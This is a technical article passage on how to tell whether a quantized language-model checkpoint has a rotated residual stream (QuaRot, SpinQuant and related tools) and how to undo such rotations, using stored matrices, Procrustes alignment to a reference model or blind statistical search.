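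When LLM Compressor rotates a model, it writes an entry called `transform_config` to the model's `config.json`. In Red Hat's QuIP-style example, this entry lists a transform on the output side of each layer's weights and its inverse on the layer's output. A fused R1 is also recorded, but its entry should list only transforms of weights, because it needs no computation at run time. If the entry gives the type as "hadamard", it nearly identifies the matrix, since vLLM's *Applying Transforms to Improve Quantization Accuracy* specifies the usual doubling construction for that type. For "random-hadamard", one would also need the signs.

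An empty transform_config is weak evidence that a model is unrotated, however. Huawei's msModelSlim, a quantization tool for the company's Ascend processors, can export models in the same format, and its format description, *compressed-tensors 格式说明*, shows transform_config as an empty placeholder. If a user rotated a model and exported it this way, the file would look like an unrotated model's.

According to msModelSlim's QuaRot documentation, when the tool saves a model in its own format, it by default saves the full matrix R1 in a separate file, optional/quarot.safetensors, under the name global_rotation. It also adds a pointer to this file in quant_model_description.json. R1 may not be a Hadamard matrix, since MindStudio's *Adapt Rotation* describes a variant that learns it from calibration data.

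AMD's Quark applies QuaRot to Llama models with a single command. AMD's guide, *Rotation-based quantization with QuaRot*, reports that Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights and activations and one scale per matrix has a perplexity of 253 without rotation and 6.70 with it. Quark has no Hadamard matrix that fits Qwen2-7B's MLP width of 18,944, so AMD's example for that model uses only the R1 and R2 rotations, and perplexity falls only from 172 to 123. The guide covers how to run QuaRot but not what the exported configuration records about it.

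| How the checkpoint was made | Documented record of a fused R1 |
|---|---|
| Meta's SpinQuant release | The model's name |
| LLM Compressor | A description in config.json |
| msModelSlim, own format | The matrix itself, unless the user turns this off |
| msModelSlim, compressed-tensors format | None in transform_config |
| AMD Quark | None |

Support in other tools is more experimental. One change to Intel's AutoRound adds a `transform_config` field and saves the Hadamard matrix for an online transform with the layer. Another adds a module that rotates Llama 2 in place.

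### Rotated releases in 2025 and 2026

Releases for Ascend processors are the easiest to identify because many have the method in their names, as in Ascend-SACT's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507-w8a8-QuaRot*. The msModelSlim documentation lists other Qwen3 models and several versions of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as models the tool can rotate, but not every quantized release of them is necessarily rotated. In 2026, vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* mentioned a QuaRot version of MiniMax-M2.5, and msModelSlim added a recipe for GLM-5.1 that includes QuaRot.

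One of these models caused the same kind of mismatch that an uncorrected probe would. EAGLE-3 speeds up text generation with a small "draft head" that proposes several tokens, which the large model then checks together. The head reads residual vectors from three layers of the large model and was trained to read them in the original coordinates. When drslark (2026), in *Support quarot for eagle3 without embedding*, paired such a head with a rotated 8-bit Qwen3-32B, the large model accepted only 7% of the first tokens the head proposed.

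drslark fixed this by loading the saved matrix and multiplying the head's input weights by it, once for each of the three layers. This head also uses the large model's embeddings, so drslark rotated those back. Acceptance of the first token rose to 74%, and the average number of tokens per step rose from 1.07 to 3.09. Each run produced only 200 tokens, but the difference is too large to be chance. The improvement also confirms that this checkpoint's residual stream is rotated, which can't be established from the name alone.

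The quantization pipelines of closed models are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they use rotations. Text or probabilities returned by an interface can't show it either, because R1 cancels before the output.

### Rotations that leave the stream alone

Some software rotates only the queries, keys or values, to make the KV cache easier to round. In 2026, *llama : rotate activations for better quantization* added this feature to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The program applies Hadamard matrices to the cache at run time, and users can switch them off with an environment variable. The rotation doesn't change the model file or the residual basis.

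R3 belongs in the same group when a tool applies it alone. In January 2026, Red Hat announced R3 for attention quantization in *LLM Compressor 0.9.0* and warned that vLLM doesn't support every scheme of this kind. vLLM's *Attention Quantization in LLM Compressor* also describes R3 support as ongoing. It reports that, with attention quantized to 4 bits, R3 raised a 1B Llama model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 26.8% to 29.6% under lenient scoring and from 18.4% to 22.8% under strict scoring. The gain under lenient scoring is only about 1.5 standard errors.

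R4 needs less new code because it rotates the input to W_down, and vLLM already runs input rotations for QuIP-style models. vLLM's developers measured a latency of 0.449 seconds for a 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B with such rotations, using a fast Hadamard routine, and 0.440 seconds without them. When ordinary matrix multiplication replaced the fast routine, latency rose to 1.29 seconds. LLM Compressor supported only R1 and R2 in version 0.7 but has since added R4.

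### Signs in the checkpoint and in the running model

When the documentation is missing, a reader can still look for signs of rotation. Nobody seems to have tested how well these signs identify rotated checkpoints across a large collection, and some are better supported than others.

| Sign | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Transform entries in the configuration | Red Hat documents them for LLM Compressor |
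| Normalization gains all equal to one | Algebra, and msModelSlim's documentation |
| Separate embeddings in a family that normally ties them | Algebra |
| Residual kurtosis near 3 | Elhage and colleagues measured it in one rotated model |
| Online Hadamard operations | WeiMa01 counted them in Meta's 1B model |
| Massive-activation tokens with two values | Gim and colleagues measured them at W_down; algebra for the residual stream |

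Transform entries are the easiest sign to check, but QuIP-style rotations and an R3 for the cache also produce them. An entry describes an R1 only if it covers the embedding and every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream.

Normalization gains of one are a sign of gain folding. msModelSlim, for example, sets the normalization weights to 1 after merging them. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such gains, judging by the checkpoints that Sweeney examined. But they don't show that a checkpoint was rotated, because other tools, such as the interpretability library TransformerLens, fold the gains without rotating anything. The gains that some models apply to queries and keys are irrelevant to this check, because R1 doesn't involve them. Some model families store the gain minus one, so a folded gain appears as zero.

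Normalization gains other than one don't rule out a rotation. The GLM-5.1 recipe combines QuaRot with a smoothing method that rescales coordinates. Such methods usually store their scales in the normalization layer, which would move the gains away from one again.

Untied embeddings suggest rotation only if the original model shares one matrix between embedding and output. Folding the final norm's gain into the output matrix makes the two differ. msModelSlim avoids this in at least one case, since its tests require it to refuse to rotate a Qwen3-VL model with tied embeddings. Fine-tuning or rounding can also make the matrices differ. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B have tied embeddings, but Meta quantizes the embedding and output layer differently in all four quantized releases, including the two without SpinQuant.

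A closer comparison of the two matrices helps here. If only the rounding differs, they are transposes of each other up to small errors. If someone folded the final gain g but didn't rotate, column k of W_Uᵀ is g_k times column k of W_E, so dividing one by the other gives a constant for each column. In a rotated model,

W_U'ᵀ = W_E' · R1ᵀ diag(g) R1

and the matrix on the right mixes the columns. The ratios then vary within a column. This check follows from the algebra, and it works only if the gains vary by more than the rounding error. Further training of either matrix could also disturb the ratios.

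Measuring kurtosis requires running the model. A value near 3 is consistent with a dense rotation, but models without outliers, such as those trained by Park and colleagues, also give this value. It is therefore much stronger evidence when unrotated models in the same family are known to have outliers. It is best to measure kurtosis in the residual stream between transformer blocks and take the median over tokens, because massive activations hardly affect the median. Block-diagonal rotations with small blocks may leave the kurtosis above 3.

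Online Hadamard operations appear in the code that runs the model, and often not in the weight file. A plain loader that omits Meta's R4 would feed unrotated vectors into a rotated W_down and produce nonsense, which also suggests that the checkpoint is rotated. But many tools use Hadamard transforms for other purposes, including QuIP-style layers and the caches in llama.cpp. *HadaCore* (2024), which presents the fast routine used in vLLM, also mentions 8-bit attention in FlashAttention-3. Finding R4 makes R1 likely, because QuaRot and SpinQuant use them together. Its absence is only weak evidence against rotation, since R1 and R2 need no online operation.

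The most specific sign of rotation appears in tokens with massive activations, such as the first token of a text. If R1 is a Hadamard matrix and the token has a single spike of size M, the values in its residual vector cluster near M/√d and −M/√d, where d is the vector's dimension. Their kurtosis is close to 1, far below that of other tokens. Two spikes of comparable size produce four clusters. A random orthogonal R1 doesn't produce these clusters.

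A learned R1 should still show the pattern if it stays near its Hadamard starting point. At a cosine similarity of 0.99 to that starting point, the clusters would spread by about 14% of their distance from zero. The main false positive comes from recording the wrong vector, because the input to a QuIP-style layer or to W_down shows the same clusters after an online transform, even if the residual stream itself is unrotated.

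### An imagined checkpoint

Suppose someone uploads an undocumented 4-bit fine-tune of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2048 coordinates. Its transform_config is empty, and the program that runs it contains no Hadamard operations. From the configuration alone, it looks like an ordinary quantized model.

The weights suggest otherwise. All 33 normalization layers on the stream have gains of exactly one, and the checkpoint stores separate embedding and output matrices. Gain folding explains both, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. However, the ratios between corresponding entries of the two matrices vary within each column, which folding alone would not cause.

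On ordinary text, the model has a median kurtosis of 3.0 in the middle layers, while the original Llama-3.2-1B has a much higher one. The first token's coordinates instead cluster around 6.6 and −6.6, with a spread of about 0.5 around each, and their kurtosis is 1.02. A single coordinate of 300 before rotation would explain this, since 300/√2048 is about 6.6.

The possible explanations predict different combinations of these observations.

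| Explanation | Gains all one | Kurtosis near 3 | Two-valued first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain folding alone | Yes | No | No |
| QuIP-style rotation inside layers | No | No | No |
| Outlier-free training, then gain folding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random orthogonal R1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hadamard R1, fixed or learned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Outlier-free training is, in general, the most serious alternative explanation to rotation. Park and colleagues' recipe can even produce separate embedding matrices, because it multiplies a different learned matrix into each. But a model trained this way has no massive activations, so it would not show the two clusters that a Hadamard matrix produces from them. Outlier-free training is also implausible here because fine-tuning the original model is unlikely to have removed its outliers.

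Together, the signs make a fused Hadamard-like R1 by far the most likely explanation, and they are enough to justify no longer using uncorrected probes. They don't give a measured error rate. Without the first-token evidence, the case would be much weaker, because folding or ordinary fine-tuning could reasonably explain the gains and the separate embeddings.

A more direct check is to compare the checkpoint's embedding rows with those of the original model, which is public. If the checkpoint is rotated, the rows' lengths and dot products should nearly match the original's, apart from rounding and fine-tuning, but their individual coordinates should not. Passing this check would leave little doubt that the checkpoint is rotated. It wouldn't reveal which rotation the uploader used, because the random signs alone allow 2²⁰⁴⁸ choices.

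## Undoing a rotation with the matrix, with a reference model, or with neither

Undoing a rotation can mean recovering the original axes or recovering the original weights. Recovering the axes is enough to interpret a model's internal vectors. If R1 is known, multiplying each rotated residual vector x' by R1ᵀ gives x = x'R1ᵀ, in which each coordinate has its original meaning.

Rounding makes the original weights unrecoverable. Each 4-bit number represents an interval of values, so many different models round to the same checkpoint, and multiplying by a matrix can't recover which one it came from. With the squared rounding error of about 2.5% estimated earlier, a weight matrix still differs from the original by about 16% of the original's norm, even after the rotation is undone exactly. This matters most for a fine-tuned model whose base model is public but whose 16-bit version was never released,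 because individual fine-tuning changes smaller than a rounding step are lost.

### With the matrix

Some checkpoints come with R1, including some made with msModelSlim. Undoing the rotation then takes one multiplication per matrix, with R1 on the left of matrices that read from the stream and R1ᵀ on the right of matrices that write to it. A Hadamard matrix built by repeated doubling is its own transpose, but some of those used for other widths are not, and applying H where Hᵀ belongs then rotates the vector a second time instead of undoing the first rotation.

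If the checkpoint doesn't include R1, a reader may still guess that it is a randomized Hadamard matrix. How much this guess helps depends on the order of the two steps. Let H be the plain Hadamard matrix and S a diagonal matrix of random signs. If the sign flips come first, R1 = SH and

x'Hᵀ = xSHHᵀ = xS

Every coordinate is back in its old place with its old size, and only its sign may be wrong. If the sign flips come after the Hadamard step, R1 = HS and

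x'Hᵀ = xHSHᵀ

If the signs in S are random, HSHᵀ is a dense orthogonal matrix with entries of magnitude around 1/√d, so the coordinates stay mixed. Recovering x requires knowing the signs, because S has to be undone before H.

For example, take the vector (14, 0.8, −0.6, 0.4) and let S flip the second sign. If S is applied before H4, undoing H4 gives (14, −0.8, −0.6, 0.4). If S is applied after H4, the rotated vector is (7.3, −6.1, 7.5, 7.1). Undoing H4 then gives (7.9, 6.9, −6.7, 6.5), in which the outlier is still spread over all four coordinates.

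QuaRot's released code flips the signs before it applies the Hadamard transform. Its function `random_hadamard_matrix` builds SH, where S is a diagonal matrix of random signs, and the code multiplies the embeddings by SH from the right. Undoing H therefore recovers each original coordinate up to its sign, which is enough to locate the outlier dimensions without knowing the random signs. Macocco and colleagues' ablation also works without them, because setting a coordinate to zero doesn't depend on its sign. A probe needs the signs because it adds up many coordinates.

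Other tools may apply the signs and the Hadamard matrix in the opposite order. If applying Hᵀ to the residual vectors of ordinary tokens raises their kurtosis well above 3, the signs came first. This test should also work on a learned rotation that stayed near its Hadamard starting point. If the rotation's cosine similarity to SH were 0.99, the diagonal entries of R1Hᵀ would average 0.99 in absolute value, so each original coordinate would reappear almost unmixed.

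### With a reference checkpoint

One can recover the missing signs or the whole of R1 from a reference checkpoint. The embedding matrix is the easiest part to compare, because gain folding doesn't affect it and each row belongs to a known token. Let A be the original embedding matrix and B the rotated one, so that B = AR1 apart from rounding. If only the signs are missing, one can compute BHᵀ and check whether each column matches the corresponding column of A or its negative.

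For a general R1, one looks for the orthogonal matrix R that makes |AR − B|² as small as possible, where |·|² is the sum of the squared entries. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which *DFRot* also solves when it fits a rotation to rounded vectors. Because R preserves lengths,

|AR − B|² = |A|² + |B|² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB)

so the task is to maximize the trace. Write the singular value decomposition of AᵀB as UΣVᵀ and let Z = VᵀRᵀU. Then

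tr(RᵀAᵀB) = tr(ZΣ) = z₁₁σ₁ + … + z_dd σ_d

Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity, which gives

R = UVᵀ

If B is exactly AR1, then AᵀB = AᵀAR1, and the formula returns R1 as long as the embeddings span all d dimensions.

As a small example, take a vocabulary of three tokens with the embeddings (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, 2). H2 rotates them to (4.95, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, −1.41). Rounding to multiples of 0.5 leaves (5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5). The calculation gives

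```
AᵀB = [ 15.5   −1 ]        UVᵀ = [ 0.68   0.73 ]
      [ 23     −5 ]              [ 0.73  −0.68 ]
```

The entries of H2 are 0.71 and −0.71, so the estimate is off by about 2 degrees. The estimate converts the rounded vector (5, −0.5) back to (3.04, 4.00).

Real vocabularies give much better estimates, because each entry of AᵀB is a sum over all n tokens. The part from R1 grows in proportion to n, while rounding errors unrelated to the embeddings partly cancel and grow only like √n. Rounding can also shrink all values slightly, but this only rescales AᵀB and leaves UVᵀ unchanged.

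If the embeddings vary equally in all directions and r is the relative rounding error of a row, the estimated rotation misplaces a vector by about

r · √(d / 2n)

of its length. Llama-3.2-1B has d = 2048 and about 128,000 tokens. Even with 4-bit embeddings, where r is about 0.16, the error would be about 1.4%. With 8-bit embeddings, which Meta uses in its quantized releases, it would be below 0.1%. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the estimate will be less accurate among directions in which they hardly vary.

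The Procrustes formula returns an orthogonal matrix for any A and B, even if the two models are unrelated. One should therefore fit R on half the tokens and test it on the other half. If one model is a rotated copy of the other, the remaining difference should be about as large as the rounding error.

W_Q, W_K, W_gate and W_up of every layer can supply more data, because they contain R1 on the input side and, in a QuaRot-style checkpoint, have no other rotation fused into them. Their reference versions need the gains folded in first. One can also run both models on the same text and align their residual vectors, but it is best to leave out tokens with massive activations, since a few such vectors would dominate the squared error.

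### Finding the right reference

Aligning the embeddings requires knowing which model the checkpoint came from. Researchers have developed weight fingerprints to test whether one model derives from another, and some of these hardly depend on the choice of coordinates.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, present a method called GhostSpec, which compares the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O layer by layer. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, combine the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ with the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K, using the 256 largest of each from the first eight layers. Leaving gains aside, a rotation changes these products as follows:

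(R1ᵀW_Q)(R1ᵀW_K)ᵀ = R1ᵀ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) R1

(R1ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(R1ᵀW_K) = W_Qᵀ W_K

The first product has the same singular values as before, and the second doesn't change at all.

Gain folding does alter both spectra. With D = diag(g), the products become

R1ᵀ D W_Q W_Kᵀ D R1 and W_Qᵀ D² W_K

If W_Q and W_K are 2 by 2 identity matrices, folding in gains of 2 and 1 changes both the singular values and the eigenvalues from (1, 1) to (4, 1). Both methods rescale the spectra before comparing them, so equal gains would not affect the comparison, but unequal gains change the shape of the spectrum. Folding the reference model's gains before computing its fingerprint makes the spectra agree except for rounding.

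The published tests of invariance don't cover this step. Zhang and colleagues reordered the coordinates of OPT-1.3B along with the normalization scales, but didn't fold the scales. Wang and colleagues prove invariance only for changes inside the attention block.

One experiment includes folding, though it was designed to test pruning. Zhang and colleagues computed the fingerprint of Llama-2-7B after pruning it with SliceGPT, which folds the gains and rotates the model before deleting coordinates. With a quarter of the model removed, the fingerprint's distance from the original stayed below their threshold of 24, while unrelated models were more than 34 away. Folding therefore probably doesn't hide the origin of Llama-2-7B, although it might affect a model with more uneven gains more strongly.

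The results for quantized copies are less convincing. The distance is 0.0156 for both the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama-2-7B, and 0.0041 for both versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Rounding to 4 bits should change the spectra far more than rounding to 8 bits, so these figures may not reflect the rounding at all.

GhostSpec also requires first undoing the transform M in a QuaRot checkpoint, because M appears only in W_O and so changes the singular values of the product W_V W_O.

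Both methods use products of matrices so that they also work when someone stretches the queries and compresses the keys to hide a model's origin. A rotation alone is easier to handle, because it preserves the singular values of each individual matrix. The embedding matrix therefore offers the simplest fingerprint, since R1 preserves its singular values and comparing them requires no folding.

### When fine-tuning has changed the weights

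If the rotated model has also been fine-tuned, the reference no longer matches it exactly. *Privacy from Symmetry* measured how quickly this defeats attempts to recover a rotation, in a setting where a client deliberately hides the rotation so that a server can run a language model without seeing the text. The client keeps the embedding matrix and the output head, rotates each embedding by a secret orthogonal matrix, and uploads the rest of the model's weights, rotated to match. The server knows which public model the client started from.

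If the client doesn't fine-tune the embeddings, the server can identify close to 100% of the tokens without undoing the rotation. Rotation preserves the length of each token's embedding, and the lengths are distinct, so the server can match them to the public embedding matrix. *Privacy from Symmetry* therefore includes fine-tuning in the defence. The researchers trained each model for five epochs on medical abstracts, choosing a learning rate of 10⁻³ to move the weights well away from the public ones. After that, matching lengths identified no tokens.

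The server can also try to recover the rotation from the weights. This is harder than aligning embeddings because the client also rotates the queries and keys inside each block. One attack estimates both rotations from the W_Q and W_K of a single block by alternately solving a Procrustes problem for one rotation while holding the other fixed. A stronger attack uses the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, in which the inner rotation cancels, as it does in the fingerprints. Every block then provides a pair of matrices related by the same secret rotation, and the server uses gradient descent to search for a rotation that fits all the pairs.

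The table shows how often the true token was among the attacker's ten best guesses. In the first column, the client fine-tuned the model but didn't rotate it, and the attacker looked for the nearest public embedding.

| Model | No rotation, nearest embedding | Rotated, single block | Rotated, all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
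| GPT-2 Large | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

These results do not show that the R1 of a quantized release is hard to find. The server in the experiment never has access to the embedding matrix, whereas a downloaded checkpoint includes it, with its rows in a known order. A release that has only been quantized also hasn't been fine-tuned at the learning rate used in the experiment, and that fine-tuning alone caused much of the attack's failure. Even without a rotation, the attacker's ten guesses included the right token for only 16.8% of tokens in the Llama model.

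The figures also describe only particular attacks, and others might do better. Both weight attacks recovered less as fine-tuning went on, which suggests that the weights contained less and less usable information. But the search over all blocks is not a simple Procrustes problem with an exact solution, and gradient descent may have stopped at a poor solution. *Privacy from Symmetry* warns that a server might do better if the client reuses a rotation or the server knows some of the text.

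The embedding alignment should still work for a moderately fine-tuned checkpoint, but its errors no longer average out as rounding errors do. If fine-tuning moved many embeddings in a similar way, the estimate of R1 would include part of that movement.

### Models trained separately

A more ambitious idea is to use Procrustes alignment between models with no common origin. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that independently trained transformers of the same design compute the same function in residual coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation. If so, a single matrix could carry SAEs and steering vectors between any two such models.

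McCann tested this on a two-layer, 104,448-parameter transformer that processes bracket sequences, and on nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one model's residual vectors, rotated another model's vectors by the best Procrustes fit on a single batch, and applied the SAE to them. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the rotated vectors. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse.

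| Measurement | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, bracket model | Below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Explained variance, Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activations, bracket model | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Correlation of feature activations, Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The large improvement in explained variance is weak evidence for shared features. In the bracket model, the same kind of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with matching mean and covariance. A rotation that only aligned the main directions of variation could therefore score almost as well as one that matched every feature.

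The correlations of feature activations are a better test, because they show whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. They rise clearly after alignment but remain far from 1. In Pythia-70m, only 15% to 51% of the aligned features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. By the standard Duan used for quantized models, about half or more of the features would count as damaged.

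The weights also suggest that the bracket models are not rotated copies of one another. If they were, the right alignment would make their weights equal. After the best alignment, the largest mean squared difference was still 0.26 to 0.30, compared with McCann's threshold of 0.001, even though the models shared fixed embedding and output matrices. Predictions about how much each component matters also carried over poorly, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69.

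The fitted rotations look random. For d = 512, a random orthogonal matrix lies about 32.00 from the identity in Frobenius norm, and the fitted ones averaged 31.99. This suggests that the two models' coordinates are unrelated, but it doesn't show that the models are the same up to a rotation, because Procrustes alignment between unrelated sets of vectors would also produce a random-looking matrix.

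One reported result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Without any alignment, at least 99% of the SAE features in Pythia's intermediate layers matched a feature in the other model's SAE with cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates were randomly rotated, the best match among 4,096 features in 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.16. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and many features hardly changed during training.

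McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them on another model. The evidence is that three vectors used without rotation changed the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much in the other Pythia models as in the model they came from. This supports the need for a correction but doesn't show that rotation works.

Procrustes alignment is more useful when the two models come from the same training run. When an SAE was transferred between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, alignment raised its explained variance at layer 3 from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for an SAE used on its own checkpoint. In the bracket model, an SAE transferred between two later checkpoints reached 0.90 to 0.95 without alignment. A late checkpoint from the same run is therefore a good reference. Alignment recovers the actual matrix for a rotated copy, but gives only a rough translation between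 separate runs.

### With neither

The rest of this section is mathematical argument rather than a report of experiments.

Without R1 or a reference model, knowing the Hadamard construction still helps a lot. If the sign flips came first, as in QuaRot, applying Hᵀ restores the axes up to sign. If they came last, a token with a massive activation can reveal the signs. If a single spike M in coordinate i dominates the token's residual vector, the rotated vector is close to M times row i of HS, so its signs are those of row i of H multiplied by the random signs in S. Dividing by row i of H leaves the random signs, up to one overall sign.

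The reader doesn't know i, but for matrices built by doubling, a wrong guess only reorders the coordinates. In the earlier example, the rotated vector was (7.3, −6.1, 7.5, 7.1), and the spike was in the first coordinate of the original vector. Guessing the second coordinate instead gives the signs (1, 1, 1, −1). Applying these and then H4 gives (0.8, 14, 0.4, −0.6), which contains the original values in a different order. The method works only if the spike is strong enough to determine the sign of every rotated coordinate. It would work for the imagined checkpoint of the previous section, where the clusters lie at 6.6 and −6.6 with a spread of 0.5.

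For an arbitrary R1, one can look for directions along which the activations have heavy tails. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard technique for separating mixed signals, works this way. Here kurtosis describes the values of many tokens along one direction, whereas the earlier test used the coordinates of one token. Let u be a direction of length one in the rotated stream. The value of a token along u is

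x'·u = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d

where the squares of the a_i sum to one. If the original coordinates are independent and have equal variance, the excess kurtosis along u is

a₁⁴κ₁ + … + a_d⁴κ_d

where κ_i is the excess kurtosis of coordinate i. Take two coordinates with an excess kurtosis of 6 each. Along either axis the value is 6, while halfway between them it is 6/4 + 6/4 = 3. Moving u to increase the kurtosis therefore leads to an original axis. After finding one axis, the search can continue among the directions perpendicular to it.

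A coordinate with normally distributed values has an excess kurtosis (κ) of 0. If several coordinates are normal, every direction among them also has κ = 0, so nothing distinguishes the original axes. Suppose ICA found all 12 outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues counted in the last layer of Llama-3-8B, and the other 4,084 coordinates were normal. More than 99% of R1's 8.4 million free parameters would remain undetermined, but the 12 directions would still be enough to repeat the ablation.

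Real activations also violate ICA's independence assumption. A sparse feature has heavy tails along its own direction, whether or not that direction is a coordinate axis. ICA might therefore return the direction of a feature that is active only on periods in place of an original axis. It could also miss an outlier dimension whose value is large but nearly constant, because such a dimension has no heavy tail across tokens.

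Maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of all the coordinates would avoid the second problem, because a coordinate that is always large adds a lot to the sum. This is the reverse of the objective in *OptRot* and *ThinQuant*. One could apply the same search to the weights, without running the model on any text. The search would still favour slanted directions if many large values lay along them.

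The folded gains provide another possible clue. For a matrix W' that reads from the rotated stream,

W'W'ᵀ = R1ᵀ D W Wᵀ D R1

If the columns of the original W pointed equally in all directions, WWᵀ would be a multiple of the identity and the right-hand side would be proportional to R1ᵀD²R1, whose eigenvectors are the old axes, provided the gains differ. The columns of trained weights aren't spread this evenly, but the unevenness might vary from layer to layer while the axes stay the same. A search for axes that nearly diagonalize these products in every layer might therefore find the old ones, even for coordinates with normally distributed activations.

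No such search can determine the original numbering and signs of the coordinates under an arbitrary R1. Kurtosis is the same for u and −u, and it doesn't depend on a coordinate's number. The training process doesn't identify them either, because Adam applies the same update rule to reordered and sign-flipped coordinates. With the usual random initialization, a model and its reordered copy are equally likely results of training. Blind recovery could find a direction that behaves like an outlier dimension, but matching it to a coordinate number in a published finding would still require a reference.
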